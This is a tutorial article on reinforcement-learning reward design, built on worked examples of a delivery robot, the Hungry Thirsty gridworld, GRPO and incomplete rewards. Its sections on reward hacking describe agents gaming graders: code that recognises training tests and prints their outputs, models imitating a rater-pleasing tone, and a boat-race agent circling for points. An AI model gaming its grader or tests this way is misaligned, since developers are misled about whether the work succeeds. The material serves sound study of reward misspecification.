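# How Reward Design Shapes What AI Systems Learn, and the Limits of Hand-Tuned Rewards

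## What a reward function is and how training turns it into behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each step or outcome during training. The system tries actions without being shown the right one, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that behaviour that scored well becomes more frequent. Engineers have used this method for board games, video games, robots and simulated driving, and it is now a standard late stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

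Whoever writes the reward function therefore strongly influences what the system does. Textbooks give little space to designing one. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found that the field's standard textbook has four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no measure of performance exists yet, even though the correct reward function is rarely clear in practice.

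### A delivery robot

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parcels from a loading bay to offices in the same building. At each moment it is in some *state*, which includes its position, its battery level, whether it holds a parcel and who is standing nearby. It then takes an *action*, such as rolling forward, turning or stopping. It chooses actions using its *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, the numbers inside it. After each action the robot enters a new state and receives a reward. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run from the bay to an office door.

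Training does not aim at the reward on any single step. It aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over the whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a case with γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the goal. An agent that needs 15 steps to reach it earns 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps earns about 0.84, so discounting alone favours finishing sooner.

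The discount factor, γ, also determines how far into the future rewards can meaningfully affect training. For a robot that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. The reward for a delivery one minute (600 steps) away would be discounted to almost nothing.

The same policy gets different returns on different runs because people step into corridors and lifts get stuck. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average, or expected, return. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return under a given reward function, whether or not anybody likes the result.

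### The reward as a weighted sum

For some tasks the reward is easy to write down. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for everything else. Protecting the queen matters only so far as it helps the player win, so it needs no separate reward.

Parcel delivery is messier. The owner wants the parcel to arrive, wants it soon, and does not want the robot running into people. The usual hand-made reward function measures each of these things separately and adds them up:

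R = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₙ·xₙ

Each x is a *reward term*, a measured quantity, and each w is the *weight* the designer multiplies it by. Suppose the first term is 1 on the step when the parcel reaches the right door, with a weight of 10. The second is 1 on any step with a collision, with a weight of −5. The third is 1 on every step, with a weight of −0.1 to penalise delay.

The robot can reach the door through the back corridor, which takes 20 steps with no collisions, or through the lobby, which takes 10 steps with one collision. Without discounting, the corridor earns 10 for reaching the door minus 2 for the steps, which is 8. The lobby earns 10 minus 1 for the steps and 5 for the collision, which is 4. If the designer had changed only the collision weight, from −5 to −0.5, the lobby would have earned 8.5 and become the better route.

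Rewards for real tasks have more terms than this. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on people outside the car and on the climate. The designer has to find all such attributes, express each as a quantity, and decide how to combine them into one number.

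The *task metric* is the measure of success the designer cares about, and it may differ from the reward. For the robot, it might be the share of parcels that arrive on time without a complaint from anyone in the building. Complaints arrive days later, if at all, so the designer rewards what the sensors can register immediately. Knox and colleagues point out that any such measure ranks policies from better to worse, and different measures usually produce different rankings. With the −0.5 weight, expected return ranks the lobby first, while a count of complaints would probably rank the corridor first.

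### How an update changes the policy

Many training algorithms exist. The family that matters most for language models is the policy gradient, and its oldest well-known member, REINFORCE, is simple enough to follow by hand. The robot completes a run under its current policy, and the algorithm adds up the return. For each action in the run, it then works out which small change to the parameters would make that action more probable in that state. Finally it shifts the parameters in that direction, by an amount proportional to the return:

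new θ = θ + η · G · ∇ log π(action | state)

θ stands for the parameters, π(action | state) for the probability the policy gave to the action, and ∇ log π for the direction of change that would raise that probability. The learning rate η is a small number that keeps each change modest. G counts only the rewards from that action onward, since an action cannot affect reward that came before it. When the return is negative the sign flips and the action becomes less probable, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), almost all algorithms that optimise a policy directly build on this result.

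In the two-route example, choosing a route is a single action, and the robot starts out taking each route half the time. The returns, 8 for the corridor and 4 for the lobby, are both positive, so the formula alone would reinforce both routes, the corridor twice as strongly. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, typically the average return from that state, which Murphy describes as a way to make the updates less noisy. The average here is 6, so the corridor counts as +2 and the lobby as −2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one parameter per route, a single trip down the corridor raises its probability from 50% to about 55%. After a few hundred trips, the robot takes the corridor almost every time.

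The reward function is not part of the policy, so the −5 for collisions affects the robot only through the size and direction of the parameter changes made during training.

If we add a third route, a service lift that reaches the door in 5 steps without a collision, the return is 9.5 and the optimal policy takes the lift. But if the robot never tries the lift, the algorithm has no return from which to reinforce that choice, and training settles on the corridor. A neural network does generalise, so an update in one state also shifts behaviour in similar ones, but those shifts also come from things the robot did. Algorithms therefore build in exploration. Some pick a random action a small fraction of the time, and others add a bonus to the reward for actions the system has seldom tried in a given state.

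Exploration is often not enough when reward is sparse, meaning zero for almost every state and action. A robot that starts with random movements in a large building may never reach the door, in which case it can't learn from its runs how to deliver a parcel. Designers often respond with shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour they expect to lead to success.

### The stages of language-model training

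The same terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus whatever text the model has produced so far. An action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a trajectory is a complete response. The reward usually comes only once, at the end of the response.

Reinforcement learning comes late in training. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and comes to imitate the full variety of that text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train it further on example prompts paired with good responses, but it is hard to collect enough of these examples. In the *reinforcement learning* stage, the model writes its own responses, a *grader* assigns each one a reward, and training updates the model as described above. As Murphy notes, one advantage of this stage is that judging a response is often easier than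 writing one, so a person who could not write a good answer can still say which of two is better.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a document published with the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a commercial example. Anthropic pretrained the underlying model on public web data, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It then used "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" (post-training covers everything after pretraining) to align the model's behaviour with a written statement of values that the company calls a constitution.

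GRPO, a widely used algorithm, applies arithmetic like the robot's to language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often about eight. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answers count as about +1.7 and the wrong ones as about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, much as the robot learned nothing about the lift.

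The results of reinforcement learning therefore depend heavily on what the model can already do after pretraining. Murphy cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning failed to produce habits such as self-reflection in a base model whose pretraining had not included them. Murphy says the general view is that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities the model already has to some extent. Developers also commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts too far from its starting point, because otherwise it can overfit to the grader.

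### Kinds of grader

Some graders are reward models that learn from human preferences, in the method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score r such that the scores predict the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

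If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%, and with a two-point lead it is about 88%. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score has no meaning on its own. Van Roy describes the same technique for agents that act in an environment. People compare two stretches of behaviour, and the model scores each stretch by summing its rewards.

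When an answer is either right or wrong, a program can grade it. The program compares the result of a calculation with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program determines whether an answer is correct, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the developer must still decide what to reward and by how much, since style, consistency and length may also matter.

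For open-ended work such as essays or research reports, developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. The judge may compare responses in place of a human rater, guided by a list of principles, or score a response against a rubric of written criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that search for sources and write reports, and its judge scores each report on each criterion separately. The rubric reward is the weighted average of these scores. For example, if a report fully meets two criteria with weights 3 and 1 but fails a third with weight 1, its rubric reward is 4/5, or 0.8. This is added to rewards for format, citation quality and use of search, with the rubric given the largest weight. The total is a weighted sum like the delivery robot's, except that a language model supplies some of the measurements.

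### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose the delivery robot registers collisions only through its front bumper. A policy that reverses through the lobby then receives no penalty for knocking into people. Van Roy illustrates the problem with the legend of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter. Van Roy also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

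Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy that training uses. Reward hacking occurs when training systematically moves a model towards outputs that score highest on the proxy while the true objective gets worse. To count cases, researchers need a measurable stand-in for the true objective. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses two sets of tests for computer code, one that supplies the reward and a fuller one that training never uses. A solution counts as a hack if it scores above a threshold on the first set and below a threshold on the second. An example would be a program that recognises the training tests and prints the expected outputs.

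Every kind of grader can be exploited. Reward models learn from what raters approved of, which can include an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, and a policy can learn to produce those instead of substance. A language-model judge passes its own blind spots on to the policy. Programs that check answers also have gaps, though they look more robust. Wang and colleagues note that most of them check only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

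### Two separate questions

A trained system can behave badly because its reward doesn't express what the designer wants, or because training didn't produce a policy that pursues what the reward expresses. A reward expresses what the designer wants when the policies with the highest expected return are also the ones the designer would choose. Knox and colleagues argue that people can and should examine this without reference to any particular learning algorithm. Even with a good reward, training may not produce a good policy. The chess reward expresses the goal as well as any reward can, but a short training run with it still produces a poor player.

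Training can also go wrong in less visible ways. In goal misgeneralisation, a system behaves well in training but pursues a different goal in new situations, even though the reward was correct. Wang and colleagues describe this as closely related to reward hacking, but the remedies differ because there is no error in the reward to correct. A language model may also show reward-seeking, changing its behaviour to match what it predicts the grader will reward.

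If the delivery robot keeps bumping into people in the lobby, the designer can tell which of the two kinds of fault is responsible by adding up the return for the lobby and for the corridor. If the lobby has the higher return, the reward function favours the bumping and further training will entrench it. If the corridor has the higher return, the designer should look at what the robot tried during training and the situations it met there before changing the weights.

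## Working out which behaviour a reward function favours

Adding up returns showed why the delivery robot kept bumping into people, and a designer can do the same before training. The designer lists a few candidate policies and calculates the return of each to see which is highest. The list should include unwanted policies, such as standing still, going round in circles or ending the run early, which are easy to forget when thinking about the intended behaviour. Training pushes towards the candidate with the highest return, provided that exploration finds it.

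### A worked case: Hungry Thirsty

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced a small test environment called Hungry Thirsty. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues) used the version described here to study how experts write rewards. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. A run lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it removes hunger for one step. Thirst arises with probability 0.1 on each step, and only drinking at the water removes it. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

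A good policy therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until thirst arises, and walks back. One expert proposed these rewards:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

The rewards seem to rank the states sensibly. The best state has the highest reward, the worst has the lowest, and the 0.3 gives some credit for drinking, which has to come before eating. But training raises the total reward over the whole run, and a modest reward can add up to a lot if the agent can stay in the state that gives it.

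One candidate policy is to stand at the water and drink on every step. The agent is then always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 a step, or 60 over the run.

The other candidate is the round trip. To simplify the calculation, we assume that the agent has just drunk, that thirst never arises on the way to the food, and that there is no discounting. We also ignore the cut-off at step 200 and consider only the average over many trips. At the food, the agent eats for 10 steps on average before thirst arises. It is neither hungry nor thirsty on nine of those steps, and only thirsty on the last. The distance between food and water ranges from 3 to 9 steps.

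| Part of the trip | Food 9 steps away | Food 3 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food (0.3 a step) | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Eat (nine steps at 1.0, one at −0.35) | 8.65 | 8.65 |
| Walk back thirsty (−1.0 a step) | −9.0 | −3.0 |
| Drink (0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total reward | 2.65 | 6.85 |
| Total steps | 29 | 17 |
| **Average per step** | **0.09** | **0.40** |

Drinking forever scores 0.3, which is more than making the long trip scores but less than making the short one does. The same four reward values therefore favour going hungry in the layout with the long trip and eating in the layout with the short one.

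The assumption about thirst overstates the value of the round trip. The chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and for three steps it is 73%. If the agent turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty, the average reward falls to about −0.08 a step in the far layout and 0.32 in the near one. Drinking forever is then much better than the trip in the far layout, and the trip is only slightly better in the near one. Booth and colleagues give drinking indefinitely as the optimal policy for these rewards. They class the reward function as invalid because a valid one has to favour the right behaviour in every layout.

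Setting the 0.3 to zero doesn't fix the far layout. Standing at the water then earns 0 a step, while the round trip averages about −0.20 a step because every step of the thirsty walk home earns −1.0. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for everything else favours the round trip in both layouts. Drinking forever earns nothing, while the round trip earns about 45 per run in the far layout and 106 in the near one.

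The same calculation can be done for another expert's rewards of −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, in the same order as before. Drinking forever earns 0.5 a step. The round trip averages 0.62 in the near layout and 0.39 in the far one, so these rewards should work only when food and water are close together. Booth and colleagues found the same result when they used a computer to find the optimal policies.

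Singh and colleagues found the same failure in a different way. They searched 3,240 reward functions on a larger grid, and some kept the agent free of thirst far more often than the best one did, yet led to little eating. Performance depended on the gap between the reward for being hungry only and the reward for being both hungry and thirsty. It peaked at a gap of 0.04 and fell quickly on either side. The expert's gap was 1.3. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Singh and colleagues scored agents while they were still learning, but that is unlikely to explain a more than thirtyfold difference.

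In an environment this small, the designer can compute the optimal policy instead of guessing candidates. Booth and colleagues used value iteration, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the best achievable return from every state. For each state, it adds each action's reward to the discounted estimate for the state that follows, and replaces the old estimate with the highest total. It repeats this until the estimates barely change. The optimal policy is then to take the action with the highest total in each state. A city street or a conversation has far too many states for this, so the designer has to compare candidate policies by hand. Finding one bad policy with a higher return than the intended one is enough to show that the reward function is flawed, but finding none doesn't show that it is sound, because the worst candidate may be missing from the list.

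### Discounting

The averages above left out the discount factor, which can change the answer by itself. Suppose an agent can either finish a task for a one-off reward of 1 or carry on indefinitely and collect 0.1 a step. With γ = 0.99, carrying on is worth

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

which is ten times the reward for finishing. Carrying on overtakes it after only 11 steps. A designer who adds a small bonus for, say, staying upright or keeping to the lane should do this division first. The total can easily exceed the reward for the task itself.

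Discounting can also make a large reward count for little if it arrives late. A reward of 10 that arrives after 20 steps is worth 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2, at γ = 0.9, and about 8.2 at γ = 0.99. If the agent could instead take a reward of 2 immediately and end the run, the optimal policy for the same reward function would take the 2 at γ = 0.9 and wait for the 10 at γ = 0.99.

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives an example in which it is easy to find the discount factor γ at which the optimal behaviour switches. From a starting state, the agent can repeat either a left or a right loop forever, and each loop takes two steps. The left loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. One lap is worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right, so the left loop is optimal when γ is below 0.5 and the right loop is optimal when γ is above 0.5.

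Knox also suggests working out how long a reward takes to lose 90% of its value. At ten steps a second, which is common in driving research, that takes 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at 0.99 and almost four minutes at 0.999.

For tasks that end, Knox advises leaving discounting out of the task definition. People don't judge outcomes by exponential discounting, and an undiscounted return is easier to interpret. The training algorithm may still need a discount factor to learn stably, and in the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, it is at most 0.999 and usually no more than 0.99. The designer then has to keep the discount factor that defines the task separate from the one the algorithm uses.

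The discount factor γ used by the learning algorithm can have a large effect on how agents behave. Booth and colleagues trained agents in Hungry Thirsty with a reward of 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. Over training, the agents accumulated at least four times as many steps without hunger at γ = 0.8 as at γ = 0.99. This result combines γ's effect on the optimal policy with its effect on learning speed, so it shows that γ should be chosen carefully but does not cleanly measure which behaviour the reward favours.

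### Rescaling, constants and signs

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the policies, because every return is multiplied by that number too. Hungry Thirsty with rewards of −10, 3, −3.5 and 10 has the same optimal policies as before. But the multiplication has to cover everything that enters the total. If developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model and multiply only the grader's score by 10, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the score. Scale can also affect how well an algorithm learns, even when the optimal policy stays the same.

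Adding a constant to the reward at every step is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies only if all runs from a given state have the same length. This is because it adds the constant times the number of steps to the return (a little less with discounting). Hungry Thirsty meets this condition because every run lasts 200 steps. Most tasks with a goal or a way to fail don't, because the agent's behaviour affects how many times it receives the constant.

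Adding or subtracting a constant at every step can change which behaviour the delivery robot's reward favours. With a weight of −0.1 per step, the 20-step corridor earned 8 and the 10-step lobby, with its one collision, earned 4. If the designer subtracts another 1 from every step, the corridor earns −12 and the lobby earns −6, so the reward now favours the lobby despite the collision. Any extra penalty above 0.4 per step reverses the order. If the designer instead adds 0.2 to every step, the time penalty becomes a reward of 0.1, and a robot that wanders the building for 1,000 steps earns 100 without delivering anything. A per-step penalty can also favour failure when failing ends the run. If the penalty is 1 per step, the goal is 15 steps away and a stairwell is 2 steps away, then reaching the goal earns −15 and falling down the stairs earns only −2, so the reward favours falling unless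 the fall has a large penalty of its own.

The reward functions in two of Knox's gridworld examples differ only by a constant. In the first, the agent gets 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. It can repeatedly step away and come back, collecting 1 each time, so reaching the goal only stops it from collecting more. The second subtracts 1 from the reward at every step, so a move towards the goal gets 0 and any other move gets −1. Stepping away now lowers the return, and going straight to the goal is optimal. Knox still objects to the second version because it rewards the moves the designer thinks are right. If the goal moves, or the designer was wrong about which moves lead there, the reward is wrong too. Knox prefers a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, which makes the return the negative of the time taken.

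In language-model training, adding a constant to the end-of-response reward does not change which response is best, so it does no harm that a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. Adding a constant to every token's reward would favour long responses if the constant were positive and short ones if it were negative. A per-step constant has a similar effect on agents whose reward model learned from comparisons between stretches of behaviour. If the stretches were all equally long, the comparisons do not determine this constant, and somebody has to set it before the agent trains on a task that it can end early.

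Multiplying a reward function by a negative number reverses its ranking of behaviours. If a designer gets the sign of the chess reward wrong, the optimal policy is to get checkmated as reliably as possible. The training algorithm still works, so it produces a system that is skilled at losing. If the original reward was 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, the flipped reward is −1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss, so the system learns only to avoid winning.

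### Why a small change can switch the policy

In the near layout of Hungry Thirsty, the round trip averaged a reward of 0.32 a step and drinking forever earned 0.30. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty rises from 0.30 to 0.33, drinking forever earns 0.33 a step and becomes optimal. The round trip's average rises only to 0.325, because the agent spends only part of the trip in that state. The change raises the best available average by about 0.01 a step, but it reduces the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry from about 106 to none.

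Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses when this happens. The central quantity is Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The results assume a discount factor below 1 and some continuity conditions that hold automatically when there are finitely many states and actions. Under those conditions, the values of actions move smoothly with the reward:

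largest change in Q* ≤ (largest change in reward) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, if no reward changes by more than 0.01, no value changes by more than 1. This bound doesn't apply to the optimal policy, which depends only on which action has the highest value. Xu proves that the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward if each state has a single best action, both under the original reward function and under every one close to it. With a finite set of actions, this means that small enough changes to the reward don't change the policy at all.

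Xu proves that when two actions tie for best, a tiny change in the reward function can make the policy jump. Xu raises the value of one tied action by a small amount ε, leaves the values of the other tied actions unchanged, and solves for the reward function that would produce these values. That reward function differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), yet it makes the raised action the only optimal one. A policy that had been taking another tied action has to switch completely, however small ε is. Choosing at random between the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, since with two of them the probability of the raised action goes from one half to 1.

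A designer can turn the bound into a rough safety margin. If the best action in every state beats the second best by at least Δ, a reward change smaller than Δ(1 − γ)/2 can't alter the optimal policy, because the two actions' values can't move enough to swap order. With Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, that allows any change below 0.005 per step. This is the worst case, and most larger changes will be harmless too. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) also proves that, when every state has a unique best action with a positive margin, the optimal policy stays the same for small enough changes to the problem.

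Tied policies have equal returns, so switching between them barely changes the return. The switch harms whatever the reward function left out or weighted wrongly, which in Hungry Thirsty was eating.

Xu argues that ties in reward are common in language models, because many wordings of an answer are equally good and a grader that checks only the final result gives every correct response the same 1, whatever its length. A small extra reward can then determine which response is favoured, which is useful when the designer intends it. Xu's example is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token by which the response misses a requested length. A correct answer that misses by 1,000 tokens still earns 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0. The penalty therefore ranks correct answers by how close they are to the requested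 length, and it can outweigh correctness only when the miss exceeds about 3,300 tokens.

Accidental differences in score can also break ties. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found that many popular reward models are highly oversensitive, even though they are good at telling strong responses from weak ones. Its theory treats a score as a measure of whether the response is good plus some noise, so two equally good responses can get different scores because of noise alone. GRPO can make this worse because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If four answers score 0.500 and four score 0.501, the updates are as large as if the scores had been 0 and 1. The paper groups similar scores together and treats them as equal, which led to better policies in experiments with one 8-billion-parameter model. A policy trained on a true tie has no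 incentive to favour either response and tends to stay near its starting point, while noise in the scores moves it in an arbitrary direction. This is why treating similar scores as equal can help even though Xu traces the trouble to ties.

Xu's remedy is entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. The optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where α sets the size of the bonus, instead of always taking the best action. With two actions and α = 1, an action that is better by 0.1 gets a probability of about 52%, which falls to about 48% if the action becomes worse by 0.1. Xu proves that the change in the policy is at most proportional to the change in reward, with a bound that loosens as α shrinks or γ approaches 1. The drawback is that the agent keeps taking inferior actions. With α = 1, it picks an action that is worse by 1 point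 27% of the time. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also settles ties, in favour of whatever that model already did.

The mathematics is solid, but it is less clear how much of the erratic behaviour of real language models it explains. Xu cites published cases, but acknowledges that the size of the change to the reward is unknown in several of them. In a more controlled test, Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model on safety, human-value and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each. A second model, trained on the same data but with a slightly modified safety reward model, had substantially different scores across a range of safety and value benchmarks. Scores also shifted substantially for a third model, trained with the original rewards but without about 200 ambiguous prompts. These results support the theory less strongly than Xu concludes, because each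 condition had only one model, and two training runs with identical rewards can also produce different models. Xu also notes that the theory describes optimal policies and leaves out the noise of training.

An agent's behaviour can change suddenly during training even when the reward stays fixed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes gridworld agents whose policy stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then changed abruptly when they found a better strategy. To show that a change in the reward caused a sudden change in behaviour, a developer would therefore have to train several times under each version of the reward and check that behaviour differs more between versions than between runs of the same version.

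## Choosing what to reward

Comparing returns can expose a bad reward function, but the designer first has to decide which quantities to reward. Knox summarizes the usual advice, found in standard textbooks by Russell and Norvig and by Sutton and Barto, as "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". For example, a chess program rewarded for each captured piece as well as for winning may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

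Outcome rewards are also easier to interpret. If a win earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected return is the probability of winning. If each captured piece also earns 0.5, a return of 3 could mean a win with four captures or a loss with six.

Designers depart from the advice mainly because success can be too rare to learn from. If the delivery robot has to pick the right one of four directions at ten junctions in a row, choosing at random will get it to the door about once in a million runs. Similarly, if a language model answers a hard maths problem correctly once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of its groups of eight answers contain no correct one, and GRPO learns nothing from them.

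Knox reports that Sutton and Barto prefer to put knowledge about effective behaviour into the initial policy or the initial estimates of return, and leave the reward alone. Supervised fine-tuning does this for language models. If it raises the success rate on that problem to 10%, about 57% of groups contain at least one correct answer. When no good starting policy is available, designers usually add rewards for intermediate steps. These added rewards cause problems, but a reward without them can also go wrong because it describes the outcome incompletely.

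### Quantities the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete reward eventually does more harm than good. In their model, a person wants more of each of L quantities. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one quantity means lowering another. The reward depends on only J of the L quantities, and a robot keeps changing the world to raise that reward as high as possible.

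Suppose the delivery robot works 12 hours a day and divides them between carrying parcels (a hours), collecting mail (b hours) and waiting for people to pass (c hours). The owner values all three, with diminishing benefits:

value = ln a + ln b + ln c

With the natural logarithm, ln, doubling any of the three adds the same amount, about 0.69. The reward leaves out waiting, so it is only ln a + ln b. The robot starts out very polite and gradually shifts its time towards what earns reward:

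| Carrying (hours) | Collecting (hours) | Waiting (hours) | Reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

Reward and value rise together until each activity gets four hours. After that the reward still rises, but the value falls. Cutting the waiting time from one hour to 36 seconds adds only 0.17 to the reward and lowers the value to the owner by 4.4. An owner who watched only the early part of training would have concluded that the reward was working.

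Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a fixed state under this process, every quantity missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted quantity were still above its minimum, the robot could still increase the reward by trading a little of that quantity for more of a rewarded one.

A quantity can reach its minimum without much harm, so their main theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one omitted quantity can fall low enough for a chosen level u, however bad that level is. Optimising a fixed incomplete reward then eventually brings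 the value down to u or below, whichever J quantities the designer chose and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The compactness condition is necessary, because without it there is some incomplete reward that a robot can maximise while the value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The delivery example meets these conditions if we measure each quantity as the logarithm of the hours, and changing the example slightly shows why each condition matters. If a fixed rule made the robot wait for at least two hours a day, it would end in the third row of the table, where the owner is better off than at the start. If an hour were worth the same however the robot spent it, every row would have the same value and leaving out waiting would do no harm. The theorem also assumes that neglecting a quantity always frees resources for something else. If waiting prevented collisions that delayed parcels,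 the robot would sometimes wait to avoid those delays. For anything missing from a reward, a designer can therefore ask whether neglecting it would free time, energy or money for the rewarded quantities, and how bad things would be if it fell to its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Whichever two quantities the designers reward, the users are eventually worse off than at the start. In practice, designers are likely to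 reward revenue, which is easy to measure, and leave out well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing any quantity that the reward leaves out. If waiting stays at 8 hours, every gain in reward is an equal gain in value. A robot that had spent one hour carrying and three collecting would move to two hours of each and stay there. Such a robot is difficult to build because it has to avoid affecting many quantities that nobody has listed.

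Another remedy is to revise the reward as the world changes. At each review, the person rewards the quantities that would currently add the most value per unit of resource. When the robot spends 2, 2 and 8 hours on its three activities, a little more carrying or collecting adds value at a rate of 1/2 per hour, and a little more waiting at only 1/8, so the person should reward carrying and collecting. At 4, 4 and 4 the rates are equal, so improvement is no longer guaranteed and the person should switch the robot off. The guarantee also depends on the robot not wasting resources. If it might destroy a lot of one quantity for a tiny gain in another, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The reviews must also be frequent relative to how fast the robot changes the world, and the robot must not interfere with them.

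Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The person rewards the quantities with the highest and lowest rates, holds everything else constant, and repeats. Starting from 1, 3 and 8 hours, the robot first evens out carrying and waiting, which gives 4.5, 3 and 4.5. Each further round brings the hours closer to 4, 4 and 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this method needs the demanding assumptions of both remedies. It also needs a person who can rank every relevant quantity, so it doesn't help with quantities nobody thought of.

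*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that such gaps are fundamental, not simply the result of poor engineering. It compares rewards to employment and business contracts, which also cannot cover every situation. People fill the gaps in a contract by considering what their community regards as wrong. For example, a cleaner whose contract mentions only floors still knows not to throw away the papers lying on them. The paper argues that AI systems will need technical tools for filling gaps in their rewards in the same way.

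### The boat race

A well-known case of a trained agent exploiting an incomplete reward comes from the video game CoastRunners. Players race boats around a course, but they score by hitting targets along the route and get nothing for their progress. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. The trained agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

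OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally. The reward itself therefore favoured circling in the lagoon, and a better training algorithm would only have made the agent better at it.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which the agent received for hitting blocks on the way to finishing. OpenAI describes them as the game's scoring system. The result is the same either way, because the agent could collect the reward for targets repeatedly and got nothing for finishing.

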